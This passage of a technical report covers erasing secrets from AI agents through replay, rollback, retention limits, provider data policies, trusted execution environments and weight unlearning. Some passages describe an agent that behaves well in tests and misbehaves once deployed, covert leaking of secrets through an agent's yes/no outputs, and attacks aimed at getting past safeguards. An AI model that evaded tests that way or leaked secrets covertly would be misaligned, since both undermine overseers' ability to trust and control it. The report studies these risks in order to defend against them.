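| What the operator does | Secret leaks in the new task | Secret leaks under at least one of six probes | Agent avoids the provider | Tokens recomputed |
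|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86–100% | 100% | 100% | 36 |
| Deletes the memory record | 86–100% | not reported | 100% | 36 |
| Tells the agent to forget | 0–72% | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| Removes the source text but keeps what the agent made from it | 39–94% | 73–97% | 80% | 200 |
| Removes the exact wording everywhere and rebuilds the session | 0% | not reported | 100% | 220 |
| Selective replay | 0% | 0% | 32% | 133 |
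| Full reset | 0% | 0% | 32% | 1,235 |

Deleting the memory record made no difference on any benchmark, because the running session had its own copies. The instruction to forget seemed to work perfectly on one benchmark only because the new task there never called for the secret. Under the six probes, the instruction failed in every session on all three benchmarks. Just asking the agent what it had been told to forget revealed the secret in 87% to 100% of cases.

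Agents whose source text had been removed still avoided the provider in 80% of trials. Unexposed agents did so in 32%, so the withdrawn preference accounts for about 48 percentage points. No agent in this test stated the preference, so a search of their replies would have made every removal method look successful. Removing the exact wording everywhere didn't help until the researchers added the provider's name to the list of forbidden words, which cut the rate to 35%. That works for a name the operator knows in advance, but the agent had written the preference into its notes in its own words.

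Selective replay matched the full reset on every measure and recomputed about one ninth as many tokens. Most of this saving comes from reusing the first part of the session, which an ordinary cache can also do. A full reset with such a cache recomputed 202 tokens, compared with 133 for selective replay. Selective replay needed fewer because half of the later turns were unrelated to the secret and the test software could identify them, so it fed them back in as text instead of having the model write them again. This advantage disappeared when every later turn depended on the secret. An operator who can't tell which turns are unrelated can still replay the session safely, but can expect only the saving from reusing the first part.

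The number of tokens replayed also followed the formula. On one benchmark, moving the secret from the first turn to the last reduced the replay from 1,218 tokens to 162, while a full reset took about 1,330 in both cases. Results were similar with two other small models. However, these sessions were short and had complete provenance. A week of work in a real mailbox would probably produce a much longer session with gaps in its provenance.

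Cutting only the secret's own tokens out of the KV cache is not enough, because the model calculated the cached numbers for later tokens while it could see the secret, so they may carry information from it. After such a cut, the secret still leaked in 13%, 63% and 93% of sessions on the three benchmarks. The agents' tool calls also differed more from the twin's than they did with no cut, apparently because the gap made the model misread the cache. Also discarding everything made from the secret stopped the leaks, but the agent then lacked summaries and plans that the twin would have had.

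### Randomness and changing sources

The proof assumes that the model makes the same random choices each time, that the replay receives the observations the twin would have received, and that the agent has done nothing irreversible outside its own system since reading the secret.

A language model usually picks each token at random from a list of likely ones, and a program can repeat those picks by starting from the same number, called a seed. But the output may still change, because computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on how many other users' requests the server is handling (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, *LLM-42*, 2026). When Gond and colleagues ran 350 prompts alone and then alongside other traffic, the outputs often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but soon after the first difference they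 had almost nothing in common.

When a server processes several requests in a batch, a model's output for one request can depend on the others. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, changed the accompanying requests and found that ordinary batching reproduced the same output in only 52.59% of comparisons. Their method, which keeps the size and layout of the batch fixed, reproduced the output every time, and one version added less than 1% to the response time of standard batching. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, obtained identical outputs on much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3. Their guarantee doesn't extend to different hardware, numerical formats or versions of the low-level software, so an operator who restores a checkpoint after the provider upgrades its servers can't count on an exact replay.

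Deterministic modes are also slow in some existing software. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, a server handling eleven requests produced 931 tokens a second normally and about 415 when a single request needed a reproducible answer. The deterministic mode in vLLM, a widely used serving program, is still a beta feature, according to its documentation page *Batch Invariance*.

For secrecy, though, exact repetition matters less than the theorem suggests. A replay with new random choices leads to a state that the twin could have reached, and the password plays no part in it. But the operator can no longer check the replay easily by comparing it with the twin token by token. With matched seeds, selective replay gave the same tokens as a full reset in all 450 comparisons. With independent seeds, Yao and colleagues found no detectable difference in behaviour, but they note that this doesn't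 prove the two methods are equivalent.

The second assumption concerns everything the agent reads. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a seed can't stop a web page or database row from changing, and they recommend using snapshots or recorded tool results for replays. A recorded result is right only if the twin would have received it too. Suppose the office agent used the password at step 34 to open the database. The twin could not have done that, so replaying the query result would give the agent information it should never have had. Human replies cause a similar problem. If the agent learned the takeover date and then pressed a supplier to sign before it, the supplier's answer comes from a conversation the twin never had. Yao and colleagues exclude such replies from their guarantee.

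Many agent programs have a rollback feature, but it may not restore everything that holds the secret. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) rolled back 1,735 task runs on five agent systems. In 67.2% of the runs, part of the agent's internal state that mattered to the task did not return to its earlier version, and in 67.7%, the replay produced a result that differed in a way that mattered to the task. Incomplete restoration is the bigger danger for a secret, because the conversation might go back to Tuesday morning while a notes file written that afternoon still contains the password. The one system that saved its files and working memory together had no such restoration failures.

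Some rollback tools deliberately keep information from before the rollback. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's context and its environment, then adds a "rewind memory" of earlier attempts so that the agent can learn from them. This is useful after a failed task, but it would defeat the purpose of rolling back to remove the password if the earlier attempt included it.

### Effects outside the system boundary

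A reset can affect only what is inside the system boundary, meaning the stores and processes that the operator can inspect, reset or delete. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) stress in *ACRFence* that restoring a checkpoint does not undo what an agent has done through outside services. In all ten of their trials with a simulated bank, the agent paid again after being restored to a point just before the payment. It generated a new reference number each time, so the bank treated the second request as new.

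Suppose the office agent emailed the database password to a supplier on Wednesday. A perfect replay would produce an agent that had never read the password, but the supplier would still have it. Neither resetting the agent, however thoroughly, nor deleting it can bring about the situation that would have existed without the leak.

A reset can also make the leak harder to deal with. The restored agent has no memory of the email, so the operator needs a separate log to find out whom to warn. If the supplier quotes the password in a later reply, the agent will read it again. Wu and colleagues found forgotten outside effects in only 2.3% of their runs, but few of their tasks involved outside services, while an agent that answers mail would create such effects continually.

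*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three requirements for exactly restoring what an agent has changed. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for the agent must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Good backups can satisfy the first requirement and suitable permissions the second, but neither helps with the third once the agent has sent a secret out.

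Waghmare and Sufi sort agent tools into five classes, from R0 for no effect to R4 for irreversible. They labelled 115 of 536 tools from 20 servers irreversible, which is 21.5% of all the tools and 57% of the 203 that change anything. These are draft labels made with AI assistance, not measurements of what happens when agents use the tools. Sufi reviewed 148 tools, also with AI assistance, and agreed with the draft label for 75, chose a higher class for 67 and a lower one for six. If those judgements are right, the draft labels overall understate how hard the tools' effects are to reverse.

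The largest class is R0, with 333 tools, and it includes reading a web page or querying a database. This makes sense because the scheme classifies tools by their effect on the world, and reading a message leaves the mailbox unchanged. But reading is also how the agent acquires a secret, and it makes later actions more dangerous. Waghmare and Sufi account for this with a guard that tracks the whole session. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every tool that could send data out as irreversible, unless the operator has approved the destination. Their policy requires the agent to ask a person before using a tool treated this way.

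They applied the guard to recordings of earlier agent runs. In all 29 successful attacks where they could identify the harmful action, the guard would have paused it and asked for approval. A simpler rule that asked only before changes would have done so in 18. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, the guard asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. It caught the 11 additional attacks only because it treated visiting a web page as a possible way to send data out. The recordings can't show whether people would have refused the requests.

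Restoring old data can erase newer work. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, whenever a colleague had made later edits, restoring a complete earlier copy erased them. An operator who restores last Monday's copy of the shared notes to remove a password could lose a week of other people's work.

### Blocking a secret at the point of use

Replay can also be impractical for an operator who has no checkpoint or doesn't know where all the copies are. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves the copies where they are and checks them when the agent tries to use them. The system labels each piece of memory with its sources. Each source has a revocation counter, which starts at zero and rises by one when the owner revokes or corrects the source. When the agent derives something from a source, the system stores the counter's current value with it.

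Suppose the agent writes a note based on an email while the email's counter is at 0. The operator later revokes the email, which raises its counter to 1. When the agent next retrieves the note, ClawMMU compares the two numbers. Because they differ, the email is no longer a valid source, so ClawMMU stops using the note's old label and treats the note as newly arrived content. If the agent then tries to use a value from the note in a protected part of a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment, ClawMMU blocks the call. The current counters are stored outside the checkpoints, so restoring an old checkpoint doesn't make the note valid again.

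This approach needs no replay, and it works for copies in backups and search indexes that the operator can't easily find, but the secret stays in all those copies. ClawMMU was designed mainly to stop forged instructions from steering an agent, and it doesn't guarantee that readable content stays confidential. The model might still read the note and repeat the password in an answer. Each tool also needs a reviewed list of which inputs to check. If the list allows the text of an email to come from any source, the agent could put the password there. Hu and colleagues have not yet built the system, so there are no test results.

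*RAMPART* (Tomczak, 2026) describes a system that acts earlier, before the model receives any input. The system keeps an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and notes as separate blocks in the computer's memory and assembles the model's input from them before each call. If the operator removes a block, the next input doesn't contain it. The input also contains no instruction to keep the block secret, so the model has nothing to reveal when somebody asks what it was told to forget. Tomczak calls this transparent erasure.

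In one test, a model called a tool in every attempt when the input contained the tool's description. After Tomczak evicted the description, the model never called the tool or mentioned its name. That is good evidence that a model can't use a description it doesn't receive. But the test didn't cover a model that had already read the description and summarized it earlier in the session, as the office agent may have done with the password.

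If the agent has copied the password into a note, evicting the original email leaves the note in place. RAMPART records who wrote each block and during which run, but not which other blocks the writer drew on, so it can't trace the email to the note. The operator can remove every block from a named run, which would delete the note along with everything useful the agent wrote during that run. Snapshots saved to disk before the eviction still contain the password, and loading one would bring it back.

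## Retention limits and provable deletion

Replay, eviction and blocking all require the operator to identify the secret first. An operator who doesn't know what an agent has read can instead set a retention limit, a rule that removes everything in a store past a certain age.

### How a limit caps the stock of secrets

If an agent reads secrets at a steady rate, the number it holds levels off once the first ones start to expire:

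Stock = secrets read per day × days each one is kept

An agent that reads 20 secrets a day and keeps each for 30 days holds 600 after 30 days. The total then stays at 600 because the agent deletes 20 old secrets for every 20 it reads. With a one-day limit it would hold 20, and with no limit it would hold 7,300 after a year.

The number of days in this formula is the lifetime of the longest-lived copy. Suppose the program deletes transcripts after a day, but one of each day's 20 secrets also gets into the agent's notes, which never expire. After three weeks the notes hold more secrets than the transcripts, and after a year they hold 365.

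A 30-day limit on each file doesn't ensure that a secret is gone after 30 days, because a summary that the agent writes on day 29 can keep the secret until day 59, and the next summary can keep it longer. Preventing this requires each derived copy to inherit the expiry date of its sources, which in turn requires a reliable record of what those sources were.

A retention limit reduces what someone can take at one moment. An attacker who controls the agent for an hour gets 20 secrets instead of 600, but one who stays for a month sees all 600 as they arrive. A one-day limit also doesn't stop the office agent from using the database password on the day it reads it.

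### Resets, separate memories and rules against writing

The simplest limit is a session reset. If the program discards everything at midnight, the stock climbs from zero to 20 during the day and falls back to zero, so on average it is half of what a rolling 24-hour limit allows. But the agent loses even what it read five minutes before the reset. Expiry dates on individual records are more flexible. An operator could keep supplier addresses for a year and anything about the takeover for an hour, but somebody would have to classify the records.

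Separating memory by task divides the stored secrets without reducing their total. If the 600 secrets are split evenly among five tasks, an attacker who hijacks the agent during one of them gets 120, as long as the agent can't search the other tasks' memories.

Some designs limit the size of an agent's memory instead of the age of its records. *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) describes an agent with a fixed budget of tokens and a policy that decides what to discard when the budget runs out. The policy may drop the oldest, least recently used or least important records, or replace several records with a summary. Each record also has a sensitivity score, so the policy can discard private details sooner. But a size limit doesn't set a date by which a secret will be gone, so an agent with little to do might keep a password for months.

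The strictest rule keeps certain information out of memory altogether. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 146 people about things they had told an AI assistant and later wanted it to forget. Their answers covered 179 incidents in 15 categories. Some of these categories, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences and stigmatised or taboo activities, go beyond the usual lists of sensitive data. The researchers recruited only people who had wanted an assistant to forget something, so the survey can't show how common the wish is.

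Existing chatbots offer temporary chats that don't contribute to memory, but the user has to choose one at the start, so they don't help someone who later regrets a disclosure. Xu and colleagues built FENCE, a filter that applies a standing rule. The user picks categories, and if a conversation includes something from one of them, the assistant can use it there but saves nothing from that conversation to memory unless the user makes an exception. Fifteen people who tried it found it more usable and trustworthy than deleting memories by hand. Their opinions don't measure how many disclosures such a filter would miss, and it also keeps useful information from the same conversation out of memory.

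### What AI providers keep

A company that uses a hosted model has to consider the provider's copies as well as its own. The retention periods below come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *API and data retention*, and from similar pages by OpenAI and Google. The last two rows show older terms, those Google (2025) published in March 2025 and those in force at Anthropic in October 2025. An API is the interface through which a customer's software uses a model.

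| Record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs on Anthropic's API | Up to 30 days |
| Transcripts of agents that Anthropic hosts (Claude Managed Agents) | Until the customer deletes them |
| OpenAI's logs for detecting abuse of its API | Up to 30 days |
| Conversations and agents stored through OpenAI's API | Until the customer deletes them |
| Consumer chats with Google's Gemini | 18 months by default |
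| Gemini chats that human reviewers have checked | Up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat |
| Consumer chats with Claude, if the user allows training | Up to five years |

For agents, the rows without a time limit matter most. An operator who assumes everything is deleted after 30 days could leave a hosted agent's transcript of the whole mailbox in place for years.

Business customers can ask for zero data retention, under which Anthropic doesn't store prompts or responses after returning the answer. OpenAI offers approved customers a similar arrangement. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists several steps customers must take to get it. Otherwise, Google may log prompts to detect abuse.

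Zero-retention arrangements have exceptions. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, the company may keep it for up to two years, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers whether or not a session is flagged. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. The arrangements also exclude features that need storage. On Anthropic's API, these include code execution, which can leave data in place for up to 30 days, and batches of requests, which are stored for 29 days. Using these features usually triggers no error message, so an agent could use one without anybody noticing that its data is no longer covered by zero retention.

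An agent can also keep information that its provider does not retain. Anthropic's memory tool qualifies for zero retention because the customer stores the files. The office agent could therefore run under a zero-retention contract and still keep the password indefinitely in a notes file on the company's server.

In 2026, retention limits conflicted with another safety measure, monitoring for misuse. From 9 June, Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slightly different prompts in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Customers in regulated industries objected. On 19 August, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep zero retention,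 and previewed automated monitoring across related interactions. Anthropic announced a comparable system on 1 September, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

Both companies' designs still keep conversations for a while, but a customer can hold them in storage it controls. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated checks on a rolling window of traffic that send any warnings to the customer's own staff. Customer-controlled storage puts the logs inside the operator's system boundary, which makes deletion easier to check. But the monitoring requires keeping the logs for a minimum period, during which they contain every secret in the traffic.

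### When the law forbids or requires deletion

Providers usually reserve the right to keep data longer if the law requires it. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted themselves. She was handling the copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers had brought against the company. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

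Wang lifted the general duty in October 2025, which let OpenAI resume normal deletion for data created after 26 September. The company still had to retain what it had already preserved and keep saving output from certain accounts the publishers had flagged. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

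The preservation order did not affect API customers with zero retention, since OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. A promise never to store data is safer than a promise to delete it later, because a court can suspend the deletion.

The law can also require deletion. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the right to be forgotten, says an organisation must erase someone's personal data "without undue delay" if that person asks and at least one of six grounds applies. For example, the organisation may no longer need the data for its original purpose, the person may have withdrawn the consent the organisation relied on, or the organisation may have processed the data unlawfully. The right is therefore narrower than Alqithami's summary of it as deletion on demand. If the organisation has made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others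 who are processing the data about the request.

Article 17 also has exceptions, including freedom of expression, legal duties to keep the data, some public health and research purposes, and the defence of legal claims. An employer might need to keep a sick note for its payroll records, but would find it harder to justify a second copy in an AI agent's notes. Of the office agent's four secrets, the diagnosis is the clearest case of personal data. The takeover price and the server flaw are facts about companies and machines, so nobody has a right under Article 17 to have them erased.

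### Arrow's disclosure paradox

Retention terms and legal duties both leave outsiders relying on the data holder's word. This is a serious obstacle when two parties don't trust each other. Economists have studied it for decades through a puzzle that follows from Arrow's point that buyers can't judge information before they have it, yet have no reason to pay for it once they do.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models an inventor who needs an investor. The invention is worth ω with the investor's help, but the inventor can get only a fraction α of that alone. If she reveals the invention, the investor can use it without paying, so she reveals nothing and earns αω. If ω is $1 million and α is 0.4, she earns $400,000, the investor earns nothing, and $600,000 of possible value is lost.

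Inventors who show an invention to an investor can use patents and non-disclosure agreements, but they have to detect misuse, prove it and pay for the lawsuit. They would not have this problem if the investor could reliably forget the invention after looking at it.

### Committing to forget

In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) imagine a pill, X, that permanently erases chosen memories of a player in a game and leaves a reminder that it has done so. The other players see him take it. In game theory, an information set is a group of situations that a player can't tell apart. Taking X merges some of the player's information sets, so he can no longer distinguish situations he could before. This breaks the usual assumption of perfect recall.

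With X, Arrow's buyer can pay into escrow and inspect the information. If he likes it, the seller gets the money. If he doesn't, he gets his money back only after taking the pill.

Forgetting can also benefit the person who forgets. In an example that Schlegel and Sun credit to Wei Dai, a pharmacist sees the same customer on two days and knows only that the most he would pay is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. If she remembers him, a purchase on the first day tells her that she can charge more on the second. The customer expects this and holds back, so she has to start at a low price of 0.3 and earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. If she forgets him overnight, he has no reason to hold back, so she can charge 0.5 each day and earn an average of 0.5 over the two days.

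The pill doesn't exist, but Schlegel and Sun argue that AI agents can do the same thing when they run on suitable hardware. Stephenson and colleagues propose that the inventor and the investor each send an agent into a secure computing environment. The investor gives the buying agent a maximum budget, and the selling agent then reveals the invention. If both agents accept a price, the environment releases the invention to the investor and the money to the inventor. If either agent withdraws, the environment deletes the session.

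The agents split the gain from trade equally, which gives a price of ω(1 + α)/2. In the example above, the inventor receives $700,000 and the investor keeps $300,000, so each is $300,000 better off than without the deal. The arrangement also tolerates some mistakes, because the budget caps how much the buying agent can overpay and the selling agent refuses offers that are too low.

### How attestation makes deletion credible

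The secure environment is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Intel, AMD and ARM all make versions. A process called remote attestation lets people elsewhere check what is running inside. A typical session goes like this:

1. Both parties read the program that will run the negotiation and calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the code.
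2. The server loads the program into the TEE. The hardware calculates the hash of what it has loaded and signs a report containing that hash, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The report also includes a new public key whose private half exists only inside the TEE.
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the hash with its own. If they match, it encrypts its information with the public key and sends it in.
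4. The program decrypts the information and runs the agents. It can send out only what its code allows, which is a contract if they agree and nothing if they don't.
5. The program ends and erases its working memory and the private key.

The hardware signs the attestation report before any secret arrives, so the report proves which program is running but not that the data was deleted. The parties conclude from the code that the program will keep nothing. Cryptographers turned to quantum keys because someone who holds ordinary data can always hide a copy. The TEE avoids that problem because neither party's agent ever holds the data outside it.

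The language model also has to run inside the protected environment. If the agents call a model on an ordinary server, the first request sends the secret outside. Running the model inside is now practical. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which the protection slowed NVIDIA's Hopper chips by no more than 7%.

### How a secret can still get out

A program in a TEE shares physical hardware with other programs, and its activity can leave traces they can measure, called side channels. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers extracted secrets from Intel's TEEs by timing the processor's cache, by watching which pages of memory a program used, and by exploiting instructions that the processor runs early because it guesses they will be needed. Careful programming reduces these leaks, but Stephenson and colleagues still list them as a limitation.

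Their remedy for very valuable secrets is to split the secret among TEEs run by different providers, so that k of them would have to collude to read it. If each breach has a probability p of being discovered, and each colluder then pays a penalty C, colluding doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than:

Φ = k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k

With three providers, a $1 million penalty and a 50% chance of discovery, the limit is $21 million. With a 10% chance, the limit falls to about $1.1 million. Attackers look for side channels that leave no trace, which reduce the chance of discovery to zero, so the penalty offers no protection against them.

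The permitted output can also carry a secret. A price reveals roughly what the agents thought the invention was worth. Stephenson and colleagues note that during the Second World War, merely announcing a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes by steering them away from dead ends. Even a bare "deal" or "no deal" passes on one bit of information. A dishonest buyer could instruct its agent to choose between them according to a binary digit of the secret, and 14 such sessions could pass on a four-digit code. Attestation wouldn't reveal this if the instruction were in the agent's private prompt and not in the program both sides had checked.

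The office agent writes letters, so its output can contain far more information than a yes or no. An operator could run it in a trusted execution environment (TEE) for the whole week and erase everything on Friday, but the deletion guarantee would not cover anything the agent had put in an email.

Provable deletion in a TEE also doesn't cover copies made before the information entered it. If the agent first read the mailbox on an ordinary server, later moving the mailbox data into a TEE and deleting it there would prove nothing about the server's logs or the agent's earlier notes. An operator who wants provable deletion has to arrange it before the agent reads anything.

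Agents may also fail to use the protection sensibly. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) gave ten language models the role of an inventor's agent and scored how much of the invention each disclosed, from 0 to 1. The models were given only text about a TEE, not a real one.

| What the agent learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE | 0.30 |
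| It is in a TEE, with no proof | 0.45 |
| It is in a TEE, and the attestation check passed | 0.47 |
| It is supposedly in a TEE, but the check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check, but a passed check had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed more than twice as much as it did with no proof, while GPT-4o disclosed about 71% less. On average, even an unproven claim raised disclosure, which an attacker could exploit. It is safer to have ordinary software verify the signature before it gives the agent any secrets, so that the decision doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

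Schlegel and Sun are right that software can forget in a way that people can't. A model with fixed weights that runs in a TEE, outputs one word and then shuts down retains nothing, and outsiders have good evidence of that. But such an agent is built to forget. A typical office agent has notes, summaries and a mail account, and in the deletion experiments, agents like this often retained a secret after their operators had tried to remove it. Files also stay exact until somebody deletes them, whereas a person who leaves the company forgets most of the old mail within a year.

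### What forgetting costs

Agents with short memories repeat work. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical AI system that looks for blood donors. People would be more willing to share their health records if the system forgot everyone it rejected, but it might then check the same unsuitable person again. With one suitable donor among 100 candidates, a system that remembers its rejections needs about 50 checks on average, while one that forgets them and picks at random needs 100.

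In theory the loss can be much larger. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) compares the best result a player can achieve with and without perfect recall. In one small game the best average score is 2/3 for a forgetful player and 3/2 for one who remembers, and in other games the ratio has no upper limit. Finding the best strategy for a forgetful agent is also computationally hard. When Tewolde and colleagues gave 61 such problems to a leading commercial solver, it finished only 28% within the time limit, although faster approximate methods often found good strategies.

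Measurements on realistic agents are more encouraging but harder to interpret. Alqithami ran 300 simulations across five memory budgets, and a policy that combined several ways of forgetting did best, scoring about 0.91 out of 1. But the score counts privacy and low running costs along with coherence, completed goals and social recall, so an agent could get somewhat worse at its job and make up for it by leaking less private information.

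An agent's forgetting can directly benefit its operator. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot that a customer can use in a free trial. If the bot remembers when the trial ends, it can behave well until then and steal the money afterwards, so a sensible customer never starts. If it can't tell whether the trial is over, cheating will probably get it caught, so it has a reason to behave well and both sides do better.

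The same effect could make safety tests more reliable. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent gains 10 points for misbehaving after deployment and 1 for behaving well, and gets nothing if it misbehaves in a test. The tester runs up to two tests, each with probability 4/5, and the agent can't tell a test from deployment. If it remembers how many times it has acted, its best plan is to behave well twice and misbehave the third time, because a third round can only be deployment. This plan leads to misbehaviour in deployment 64% of the time. If the agent forgets each earlier round, its best plan leads to misbehaviour in deployment about 22% of the time, because it usually either behaves well or gets caught in a test.

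## Removing learned information from model weights

Retention limits, resets and replays do not change the model's weights. These measures are enough for most agents, but training a model on what an agent has read does change its weights. The weights are billions of numbers, and no single one contains the password, so the operator has no record to find and delete.

### How a secret gets into the weights

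A company may fine-tune a model on its agents' transcripts, which means training it further on these records of past work so that it does similar work better. If the transcripts include the week the office agent worked in the mailbox, the new weights may encode the database password. Continual learning repeats such updates as new records arrive. A provider may also use its customers' conversations to train later models.

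In 2026 this use of conversations probably affects the most people, since it can apply to ordinary consumer chats. Business agents are less exposed. Under OpenAI's default settings for business accounts, the office agent's transcripts would reach the weights only if the company chose to fine-tune on them. Outsiders can't easily see how many companies do this. Few deployed agents use continual learning.

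A model may not remember a secret it has trained on. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that memorisation varies between examples and between models. A password that occurs once in a thousand transcripts may leave no usable trace, but a takeover date that comes up in forty messages probably will leave one. The operator can't easily tell whether the model remembers a secret, because a model that doesn't reveal it in response to one question may still reveal it in response to another.

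### Retraining without the data

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. Its strict form, exact unlearning, applies the standard of the never-exposed twin to weights. Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data produce different weights, and the definition that Xu and colleagues give therefore compares probabilities:

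distribution of U(θ, F) = distribution of A(D without F)

D is all the training data, F is the part to forget, and A is the training procedure. θ stands for the weights that A produced from D, and U is the unlearning method. For exact unlearning, U(θ, D, F) must produce every possible set of weights with the same probability as A(D \ F), which is training from scratch without F. Matching the retrained model's answers on a list of test questions isn't enough.

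Retraining from scratch without F meets this definition automatically, but for a large model it is extremely expensive. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2021 proposal by Bourtoule and colleagues that lowers the cost by splitting the data into shards and training a separate model on each. The system then combines the models' answers. With 20 equal shards, removing one email means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data. The saving shrinks if the secret is spread across several messages. If the operator also wants to remove eight messages that imply the secret, and all nine are scattered at random, they fall into about seven shards on average, so more than a third of the training has to be repeated. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which tends to make it weaker.

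An operator who fine-tunes a model has an easier option, because the agent's secrets enter the weights late in training, during the fine-tuning. If the operator has kept the earlier version of the model, it can repeat the fine-tuning from there without the mailbox, much as selective replay restores a session to the step before the secret arrived. This takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original model. The option is less attractive with continual learning, because the operator may have to repeat months of updates.

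### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods start from the trained weights and adjust them, usually with a short extra round of training. One of the simplest, gradient difference, minimises this quantity:

L = −L(forget) + α × L(retain)

L(forget) is the model's average loss on the text it should forget, and L(retain) is its average loss on text it should still know. Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at 0.001, it is about 6.9. Ordinary training lowers the loss, but the minus sign before L(forget) makes training raise it on the text to forget. The second term keeps the model good at predicting the text it should still know, and the operator sets its weight, α. With α at zero, the method becomes plain gradient ascent, which can easily ruin the model because nothing limits how far the loss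 can rise.

Representation misdirection, or RMU, pushes the model's internal activations towards a random direction when the model processes text about the unwanted subject, and keeps them close to their original values on other text. A third approach trains the model on false answers, such as several wrong dates for an event.

### Hidden or removed

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning methods remove facts from a model's weights or only make them harder to access. They count a fact as removed if the weights after unlearning would have been the same, apart from random variation, if the fact had been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, the weights should look the same as if the date had been 1949. A model that always avoids the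 true answer does not meet this definition, because if there are two possible dates, the one it avoids must be correct.

Nobody can check this directly, so Deeb and Roger used a practical test. They collected facts that can't be worked out from one another and applied unlearning to all of them. They then trained the model again on four fifths of the facts and asked it multiple-choice questions about the remaining fifth. Since the extra training didn't contain the answers to those questions, the model could answer them only if the information was still in its weights. The result is a recovery rate:

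Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after the extra training / accuracy of the original model after the same training

The recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods for facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, its original training on a huge body of text. This held for the dates of historical events, general exam questions and questions about hazardous knowledge. In one test with RMU, the recovered accuracy stayed high even when the researchers made the unlearning strong enough to badly damage the model's other knowledge.

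The agent's case is closer to Deeb and Roger's fourth set of facts, the birth years of invented people, which the model learned through fine-tuning. The recovery rate was under 35% with gradient difference and with false answers, though still high with RMU. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so the first two methods seem to have removed most of what the test could detect. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. However, they had only one such dataset, and another of their experiments shows that a low score can be misleading even for fine-tuned facts. They taught a model birth dates by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts must have remained in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35%, but training on other facts quickly brought it back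 to 83%.

Some removed knowledge comes back without any training. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tried six methods on three models and found that rewording a question could bring back much of the supposedly removed knowledge. Unlearning that was harsh enough to prevent this tended to wreck the model's general abilities. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, point out that a model may also work out a missing fact from others it still knows. They get deeper forgetting by also unlearning some of the supporting facts. In the deletion experiments on agents' memories, messages that implied a secret caused the same difficulty.

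### Why harmless training brings facts back

Further training on harmless text can restore removed information, even without an attacker. In earlier work, researchers removed a passage of a Harry Potter novel from a model, then trained the model on general descriptions of the characters, and it reproduced the passage. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that the form of the sentences in the new text matters more than a topic shared with the removed text, which had been the usual explanation. They repeated the earlier comparisons with equal amounts of training, and in the Harry Potter test, meaningless Latin filler text restored about as much as text about the characters.

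The main experiment in one study used a model fine-tuned on the biographies of 200 invented authors. The researchers applied unlearning to ten of these authors and checked whether the model could still give their full names. They then trained it further on one of two sets of harmless questions. The first set covered other facts about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The second covered the full names of different authors, with questions in the same form as those about the removed names. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set brought back none of the names, however long it continued, while training on the second brought names back after a few updates.

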